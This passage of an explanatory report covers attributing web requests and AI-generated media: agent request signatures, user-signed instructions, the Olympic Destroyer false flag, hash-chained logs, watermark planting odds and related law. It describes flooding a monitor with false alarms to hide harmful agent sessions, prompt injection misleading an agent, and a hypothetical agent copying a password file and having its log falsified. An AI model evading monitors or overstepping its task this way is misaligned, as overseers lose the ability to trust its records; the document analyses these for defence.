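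The definition of a fake matters just as much. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied their company's website logs from October and November 2026. Cloudflare, which delivers the site's pages and checks known bots, hadn't verified 50.6% of the requests that gave the name ChatGPT-User, but only 1.0% came from networks not listed for that assistant. Counting every unverified request as fake would therefore give about fifty times as many fakes as counting only those from unlisted networks. For Perplexity-User, the assistant of the AI search company Perplexity, the two figures were 100% and 99.1%. Either nearly all of those requests were fake, or the real assistant used networks that weren't on the list.

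A site can avoid some of these difficulties by judging visitors by what they do. Cequence advises treating a visitor that only fails to sign in as an attacker, whatever name it gives, and saving extra checks for payments and account changes. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, so most honest agents would never encounter those checks. Judging behavior protects the site but doesn't reveal who was responsible for an attack.

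### How an agent signs a request

A standard called Web Bot Auth would let agents prove their names with digital signatures. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the September 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Suppose an agent wants to look up prices on a hotel's website:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
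2. The agent lists what it will sign. This includes at least the name of the hotel's site, the web address of the public key, the time of signing, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key.
3. The agent signs the list with the private key k, which gives the signature s = Sign(k, site, key address, time, expiry, key code). It sends the signature and the list along with its request.
4. The hotel's server fetches the public key from the web address in the request, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
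5. The server uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that it hasn't expired. If the check succeeds, the server attributes the request to the owner of that web address.

A thief who gives only the agent's name would fail the last step, because he can't sign without the private key. The hotel can set different rules for each operator whose signatures it recognises, wherever the requests come from.

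A genuine signature can still end up on the wrong request. If the agent signs only the minimum, the signature isn't tied to a particular page or action, and anyone who gets hold of it could reuse it on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can limit reuse further by also signing the page's address, the type of request and a hash of the request's contents. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, told another of the task force's groups that he and Jonathan Hoyland worried such signatures might not be secure enough. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that it would be useless on any other connection.

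The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can stop publishing it, but each site will accept the thief's signatures until it updates its saved copy.

Erasing the signature takes no effort, since an agent can simply not sign. Meunier and Major therefore warn that a site cannot tell from a missing signature whether the visitor is a person, an honest bot or an attacker. Most web requests have no signature, just as most photographs have no provenance record.

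### Who gave the instruction?

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the request, but not who wanted the action. Suppose a signed request cancels a guest's hotel booking. The guest may have asked the agent to cancel it, the agent may have misunderstood a question about the cancellation policy, or it may have read a web page containing instructions written to mislead it. The signature would be equally valid in every case. It also doesn't prove that an AI was involved, since an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes.

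*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes that users sign their messages to an agent, to connect its actions with their instructions. The signature covers the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number. The system rejects messages more than 300 seconds old by default, and any whose random number it has seen before. Whenever the agent uses a tool, such as a program that sends email, it has to cite the user's current message. A claim on a web page that the agent's owner has approved a payment has no effect, because the owner's key didn't sign it.

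This would help an investigator identify whose message the agent was acting on, but not whether the agent did what the user meant. An agent told to tidy a calendar could cite the right message and still delete the wrong appointment.

Like Canon's old system, the design relies on a shared secret key (through an HMAC), so whoever checks a user's messages could also forge them. Web Bot Auth forbids such shared keys, partly because they let a signer plausibly deny having signed.

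### Olympic Destroyer

Investigators faced planted traces of actions well before AI agents. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It included a wiper, a program that destroys files.

Programming tools leave traces in the software they produce, much as cameras do in photographs. One such trace is the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's tools add to Windows programs to describe the tools used to build them. The security company Kaspersky reported on its Securelist site that the wiper's Rich header was identical to one in earlier malware from Bluenoroff, part of the Lazarus group. Investigators had linked Lazarus to North Korea and blamed it for the attack on Sony and the WannaCry malware. According to SecurityWeek, the header appeared in no other files in Kaspersky's database.

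Both wipers also deleted files by overwriting them with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes. Kaspersky considered this only weak evidence, partly because Bluenoroff's version also renamed each file. Cisco Talos, another security research group, pointed out that two groups of attackers may have taken code from the same source, and that some attackers include features of another group's malware to mislead analysts.

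Kaspersky began to doubt the match after an investigation at one of the South Korean targets found evidence that didn't fit Lazarus. Its researchers compared the header with the rest of the wiper and found that the header didn't describe the program it was attached to. They concluded that someone had deliberately copied it from Bluenoroff's malware. A second version of the wiper, uploaded to a malware-scanning service on 9 February, supported this conclusion.

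The attackers had made the same kind of mistake as a forger who plants a camera's fingerprint in a file that doesn't otherwise look like it came from that camera. The exact match, which had seemed like excellent evidence, showed only that the header came from Bluenoroff's malware, not who had put it there.

Exposing the false trace also didn't identify the real attackers. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (March 2018) left that question open. It noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had used before, but a careful impostor could have copied those habits too. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, in a statement cited in *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

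### Deliberate false alarms

Someone can also plant suspicious signs to wear out the people who respond to a monitor's alerts. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. It flags 9 of the harmful sessions and about 100 harmless ones. The staff can investigate 120 alerts a day, so they get through them all.

Then someone causes another 1,000 harmless sessions to set off the monitor. The staff now have 1,109 alerts and still have time to review only 120. The monitor detects as many harmful sessions as before, but if the staff choose alerts at random, they will find only about one of the 9.

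The obvious way to reduce the number of alerts is to make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful sessions, which may be what the attacker wanted.

Staff may do better to group alerts that seem to have a common cause. If the 1,000 extra alerts are nearly identical, staff can investigate a few and still have time for other alerts. They should keep checking a random sample from the group, in case some come from a harmful session. They can also reserve time for the actions that could do the most damage, such as large payments. They can keep a record of the alerts nobody read, because someone may otherwise take the lack of a finding as evidence that nothing happened.

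False alarms can do harm even if the staff have time to investigate them all. People stop trusting a monitor that is usually wrong, and they may ignore it or switch it off. When it then detects a real theft, the person responsible can point to its past false alarms and call this another mistake. This is a version of the liar's dividend, and planting false alarms increases it.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

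After an incident, investigators depend on logs, so an attacker may want to change them. A hash-chained log makes such changes detectable by including the hash of each entry in the calculation of the next. For three entries E₁, E₂ and E₃, the hashes are

h₁ = H(E₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, E₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, E₃)

In the earlier example, an agent copies a file of passwords while fixing a bug. The second entry in its log records the copying, but someone later changes that entry to "Opened the test file". The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

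| Original entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 Read the bug report | 7a3f | 7a3f |
| 10:01 Copied the password file | c91e | 58d0 |
| 10:02 Ran the tests | 04bd | e6a2 |

Changing the second entry also changes the third hash, even though the third entry stays the same. If the attacker leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates them will notice the mismatch. But the method uses no secret, so the attacker can recalculate the hashes too and produce a consistent log.

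The log's owner therefore has to keep a copy of the final hash, 04bd, somewhere the attacker can't change it. She could send the latest hash to another organisation every minute. The altered log ends in e6a2, which won't match the copy. Comparing the hashes also shows whether someone has deleted or reordered entries, even if he only cut off the last one. The copy can't protect entries written after she last sent a hash.

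If the hashes match, the log contains the same entries in the same order as when she sent the final hash, but the entries may still be false. Suppose the recording program wrote "Opened the test file" at 10:01, while the agent was copying the passwords. The program would compute the hashes from the false entry, and every later check would succeed. The checks would also succeed if the program recorded nothing at 10:01, or if someone else copied the passwords and the program attributed this to the agent.

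Signed provenance records have the same limit. If an entry is false, the chain protects it from later changes too. An honest operator who discovers the error should add a correction at the end rather than rewrite the entry.

### Recording actions as they happen

An image analyst usually receives a finished file from a stranger and has to infer how it was made. A website owner is in a similar position, because she sees an agent's requests but not what led to them. The agent's operator can do much better, because he can decide in advance what to record and can record the same action in several places.

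In the stolen-password example, the agent might report that it had opened a test file. The operating system could separately record which file the agent opened, and the network could record how much data left the building. If these records disagree, the operator knows something is wrong. An attacker would have to make all the records agree to plant a convincing false history, which is harder than copying one header.

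Unlike a photograph, an agent may produce part of the record used to check it. It writes the explanations of its actions that a monitor reads, and chooses the commands that the log lists. If it can also write to the log files, it may change them by mistake or because someone has misled it. The most useful entries therefore come from a program that the agent can't alter, running on a separate machine if possible.

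Records aren't independent if they rely on the same source. For example, an operating system's log and a network log may both take the user's name from one sign-in service. If that service wrongly identifies the agent as its user, both logs will show the same wrong name.

Good records can also clear an agent of someone else's actions. The developer whose agent's name appeared in the attack on the marketplace could compare the 414,210 visits with its own logs. If the logs contained no such visits, and an outside organisation held hashes of the logs from that week, the developer could show that it hadn't removed the entries afterwards. The marketplace would still have to trust that the logs were complete when they were hashed.

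## How much is a detection result worth when marks can be erased and planted?

A positive result that would be almost conclusive without tampering can become weak evidence even if only a few people plant marks. We can measure how much weaker it becomes with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

### A worked example

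Suppose a detector finds 98% of intact watermarks and wrongly reports a mark in one unmarked picture in a million. An investigator wants to know whether a disputed picture came from an AI generator that marks all its output. If nobody plants or removes marks, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of

0.98 / 0.000001 = 980,000

Before the check, she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the picture is AI-generated, or odds of 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies those odds by 980,000, to about 109,000 to 1, which makes her practically certain.

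Now suppose that 5% of the authentic pictures in dispute carry a planted mark, and that the detector finds planted marks as often as genuine ones. It then reports a mark in 4.9% of authentic pictures, and the ratio falls to

0.98 / 0.049 = 20

Suppose also that 60% of the AI-generated pictures have lost their mark. The detector finds 98% of the marks in the other 40%, so it reports a mark in only 39.2% of AI-generated pictures. The ratio is now

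0.392 / 0.049 = 8

After a positive result, the investigator's odds that the picture is AI-generated are 8 to 9, a chance of about 47%. In 1,000 such disputes, 100 pictures would be AI-generated and 900 authentic. The detector would report a mark in about 39 of the AI-generated pictures and 44 of the authentic ones, so slightly more than half of the positive results would come from authentic pictures.

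A missing mark is also weak evidence. The detector finds nothing in 60.8% of the AI-generated pictures and 95.1% of the authentic ones, a ratio of about 0.64. This lowers the investigator's estimate of the probability that a picture is AI-generated from 10% to about 7%. Without any removal or planting, a missing mark would have lowered it to about 0.2%.

If e is the share of AI-generated pictures that have lost their mark, and p is the share of authentic ones with a planted mark, the ratio for a positive result is roughly

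(1 − e) / p

as long as p is much larger than the detector's own false-positive rate. The detector's accuracy has dropped out of the formula. A perfect detector would also give 0.4 / 0.05 = 8, so a provider who wants positive results to mean more has to make marks harder to plant or remove.

The next table keeps the 60% loss and the one in ten starting estimate, and varies the amount of planting.

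| Authentic disputed pictures with a planted mark | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Chance that the picture is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 392,000 | 99.998% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 8 | 47% |

These attack rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The true share of forgeries may be close to zero today, since there is no publicly confirmed case of a forged invisible watermark on a disputed real picture. But p also includes real photographs that got a genuine mark from a trivial AI edit, and making such an edit is much easier than forging a mark. The result also depends on the starting estimate. An investigator who began at even odds would end at 89% with the same ratio of 8.

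### Why disputed pictures are unusual

Developers usually measure error rates on a broad sample of pictures. A disputed picture isn't a random draw from that sample, because a planted mark can be the reason for the dispute.

Suppose someone plants a mark in 1 of every 100,000 authentic photographs, or 100 out of 10 million, and half of those 100 end up in a dispute. Of the remaining photographs, perhaps 1 in 10,000, or about 1,000, end up in a dispute for some other reason. Planted marks would then be present in 50 of about 1,050 disputed authentic photographs, or nearly 5%, compared with only 0.001% of all authentic photographs. A test on 10,000 random authentic photographs would probably not include even one with a planted mark.

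Selection also affects which AI-generated pictures remain in dispute. Fact-checkers had a quick answer about the picture of Mitch McConnell in hospital because they found SynthID in it. Fakes without a mark are harder to settle, so they probably make up a larger share of long disputes than of fakes in general.

The detector may also make more accidental errors on disputed pictures, such as those from war zones, because they are often blurred or heavily compressed.

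### When two signals count as one

An investigator with two independent signals can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two positive results with a ratio of 8 each would give 64, and raise a one in ten estimate to about 88%. But if the same attacker can plant both signals, she has to ask how much the second adds once she knows the first. For signals A and B, the correct multiplier for B is

Pr(B | A, AI-generated) / Pr(B | A, authentic)

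If everyone who plants A also plants B, and every AI-generated picture that keeps A also keeps B, the multiplier is 1. The second signal then adds nothing, and the combined ratio stays at 8. If only one in five people who plant A also manages to plant B, the multiplier is 5, the combined ratio is 40, and the estimate rises to 82%. A second signal is therefore more useful the harder it is for someone who fakes the first signal to fake it too.

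Signals that look separate can easily come from one edit. A trivial AI edit to a real photograph, for example, can add both a genuine watermark and a genuine signed record. The Plug-and-Plant attack redraws a photograph with an AI model while planting a watermark, so a detector designed for unmarked AI content might flag the result too. Redrawing a picture may also damage its watermark and its perceptual hash together. Young and colleagues expect that the most advanced attackers, such as governments, could undermine even state-of-the-art signed records, watermarks and perceptual hashes.

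Evidence that the attacker couldn't reach is more valuable than another test of the same file. For a photograph of a demonstration, such evidence might be the original file on the photographer's memory card, or a video that a stranger took from across the street.

### How to report a result

Developers should publish the rates of both missed marks and false detections under attack, along with what the attacker knew and how much he could change the picture. A single average can hide a weakness to one kind of attack. For example, Gaussian Shading scores 99.9% after removal attacks but only 16% on forgeries, and the average is 58%.

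A detector should also be able to return "undetermined". Under one rule from Böhme and Kirchner, it does so unless the most probable explanation reaches a minimum probability. Suppose the investigator in the worked example requires 95%. The probability that the picture is AI-generated is 47% after a positive result, and the probability that it is authentic is 93% after a negative one, so she should report "undetermined" in both cases. If she required only 90%, she could call the picture authentic after a negative result, but the probability that it was authentic was already 90% before she ran the detector.

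When a result is undetermined, it helps to give the reason as well, because "no mark found", "the record and the watermark disagree" and "the service was unavailable" call for different next steps.

A report of a positive result should claim no more than the detection supports, which rules out "This picture is fake." A better report would say, "The detector found a SynthID watermark in the lower left of this file. A tool that uses SynthID probably generated or edited that area, unless someone planted the mark." The reader can then look at the lower left and judge whether it matters.

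The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories' detection tools to indicate, where technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. Users must also be able to download a digitally signed copy of the result, with a hash of the file, an identifier for the tool and the time of the check. When a fault in Gemini produced false SynthID results, a signed copy would have let other people confirm which file the tool had checked instead of trusting a screenshot.

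Photographers and newsrooms can prepare for a dispute by keeping the untouched original and a custody record of who held the file, when they passed it on, and its hash each time. If a detector finds an AI watermark in a later copy but not in the original, that suggests someone added the watermark to the copy or the detection was a false positive.

The date of the first hash matters because an unmarked file that appears only after the accusation could be a marked file with its watermark removed. If the photographer sent the hash to her editor on the day she took the picture, that explanation holds only if she prepared the deception in advance.

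### Should the public see weak results?

Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider showing the public only signed records that match the file, and leaving weaker signals to investigators. Any weak result the public sees should look clearly different from a strong one.

The main argument for this policy is that people read too much into results such as "AI watermark found". The policy also takes away much of the reward for planting a watermark, because the public tool would show nothing for a copied one, and it would make the tool harder to use for testing forgeries. Young and colleagues want companies to add protections such as multiple watermarks or unique keys before opening watermark detectors to everyone.

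The McConnell picture is a good argument against the policy. Its watermark had survived screenshots, but a screenshot can't match a signed hash. A tool that strictly followed the recommendation would therefore have shown ordinary users nothing about one of the year's best-known fakes, and they would have had to wait for someone with special access.

Restricting access also gives a lot of power to whoever decides who counts as an investigator. A large newspaper will probably qualify, but a local activist with a disputed video may not. Young and colleagues suggest that if people start to distrust pictures without signed records, tools might need to display "provenance cannot be asserted" instead of showing nothing.

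Hiding every weak result seems too strict for image watermarks, given how useful they have been to fact-checkers. Showing weak results separately, with the affected area and a plain statement of what they can't prove, would keep most of the benefit. This depends on readers noticing the difference, and Young and colleagues leave testing displays to later research.

The law already limits which detection results companies can withhold. California requires large AI providers to offer a free public tool that outputs any system provenance data it detects, which leaves little room to withhold a weak result. The European code makes detection public when the public may see the content, but lets companies reserve results for plain-text watermarks and for detection without a mark for verified experts. These experts, who include journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, must get free access with unlimited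 checks. Unlimited access is convenient for honest users, but it would also make a stolen expert account valuable to a forger.

### Do the rules cover planted marks?

| Rule | Dates | Removed marks | Planted marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Applies from 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Covered by a general duty of robustness | Not named |
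| EU code of practice | Published 10 June 2026; voluntary | Covered | Covered |
| California AI Transparency Act | Operative from 2 August 2026, with more duties from 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 | Covered | Not named |
| Draft US Rule of Evidence 901(c) | Not in force | Not named | Not named, but the draft deals with claims that evidence is fake |

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

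The European Commission's guidelines on the article (2026) define reliability as distinguishing AI content from other content in "nominal conditions", and robustness as doing so despite ordinary alterations and adversarial attacks. The definition of robustness doesn't mention planted marks, but it arguably covers them, because a planted mark makes a detector confuse the two kinds of content. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the guidelines apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations are ready.

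The guidelines could make it slightly harder to carry out one easy attack, which is to get a genuine AI watermark onto a real photograph by making a minor edit. Providers don't have to mark standard edits, such as removing dust spots or adjusting colours a little, and an attacker can't use these edits if the provider leaves them unmarked. But the provider may still choose to mark them, and must mark the insertion or removal of people or objects that changes a picture's meaning. It isn't obvious whether changing one face in a crowd counts as minor. The guidelines also exempt AI agents' web requests and browser actions, so the marking duty doesn't help a website identify an agent.

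The code of practice is the only one of these rules that clearly deals with both attacks. It requires signatories to test their systems against copying, removal, regeneration and modification of marks, and to measure whether the systems can recognise when someone has changed a mark to misrepresent the content's origin. For most images, video and audio, signatories must also use at least two kinds of marking, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

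The code's measures on reliability and robustness are weaker than they sound because they set no maximum error rate and let companies decide which attacks are plausible. Companies can also use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's page on it. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026. Companies can therefore use it to show that they comply with the Act.

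Article 50(4) separately requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so. The code offers an optional EU icon for this, which anyone may use freely, so people can also paste it onto real pictures, as they did with the Sora logo. Young and colleagues consider attacks on such visible marks inevitable and want regulators to plan for the confusion they cause.

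The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), as amended in October 2025, requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. The law firm Morgan Lewis confirms in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) that these first duties took effect on 2 August. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

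The Act does not also require that a disclosure be difficult to copy onto other content. A provider could comply with a watermark that is very hard to remove but easy to forge, roughly the combination researchers found in some semantic watermarks.

California's later duties also protect marks of authenticity. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from uploads, as far as is technically feasible, and must show users when such data "reliably indicates" that content came from AI or a camera. The word "reliably" might let a platform ignore a mark it suspects is false, but the Act doesn't explain how to judge reliability. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must embed a hidden disclosure by default, again as far as is technically feasible. If manufacturers use signed records to comply, more photographers should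 have a signed original to show.

### Disputed evidence in American courts

To introduce a video under the current US Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it authentic. The *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) of the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes a draft Rule 901(c) for alleged deepfakes. The opponent would first have to offer enough evidence for a finding that the video is a deepfake. The party relying on the video would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

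The first step would protect genuine evidence from a bare claim of fakery, and so limit the liar's dividend. It would protect less against a planted watermark, because a positive result from a respected detector might be enough to reach the second step. With the worked example's figures, a positive result leaves a 53% chance that the item is authentic, which barely passes. If the starting chance of a fake were one in five instead of one in ten, that chance would fall to 33%, and the party would need other evidence, such as an original file with a good custody record.

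The committee had prepared this draft by May 2026 but had not approved it. Another proposal, Rule 707, would have applied the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. That could include a detector's report. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that the committee didn't advance Rule 707 in May, after receiving more than 70 written comments. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

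One reason to wait is that few cases have come to light so far, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026), which reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta. A forthcoming law review article, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), offers an argument against waiting. The existing rules leave authenticity to judges and juries, and the article questions whether people can tell real media from synthetic media well enough for this to work. If they can't, the number of known cases may be low partly because nobody noticed some of the fakes.

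Canada has issued guidance for judges instead of a new rule. The guidance isn't binding, as Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, and it warns both that fabricated evidence may pass as genuine and that someone may attack genuine evidence as fake. Under the guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it out of hand. In one of the cases it cites, *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. A planted watermark would be a harder case because it would give the claim some support. The judge would have to rely on the custody record and on cross-examination of whoever had held the file.
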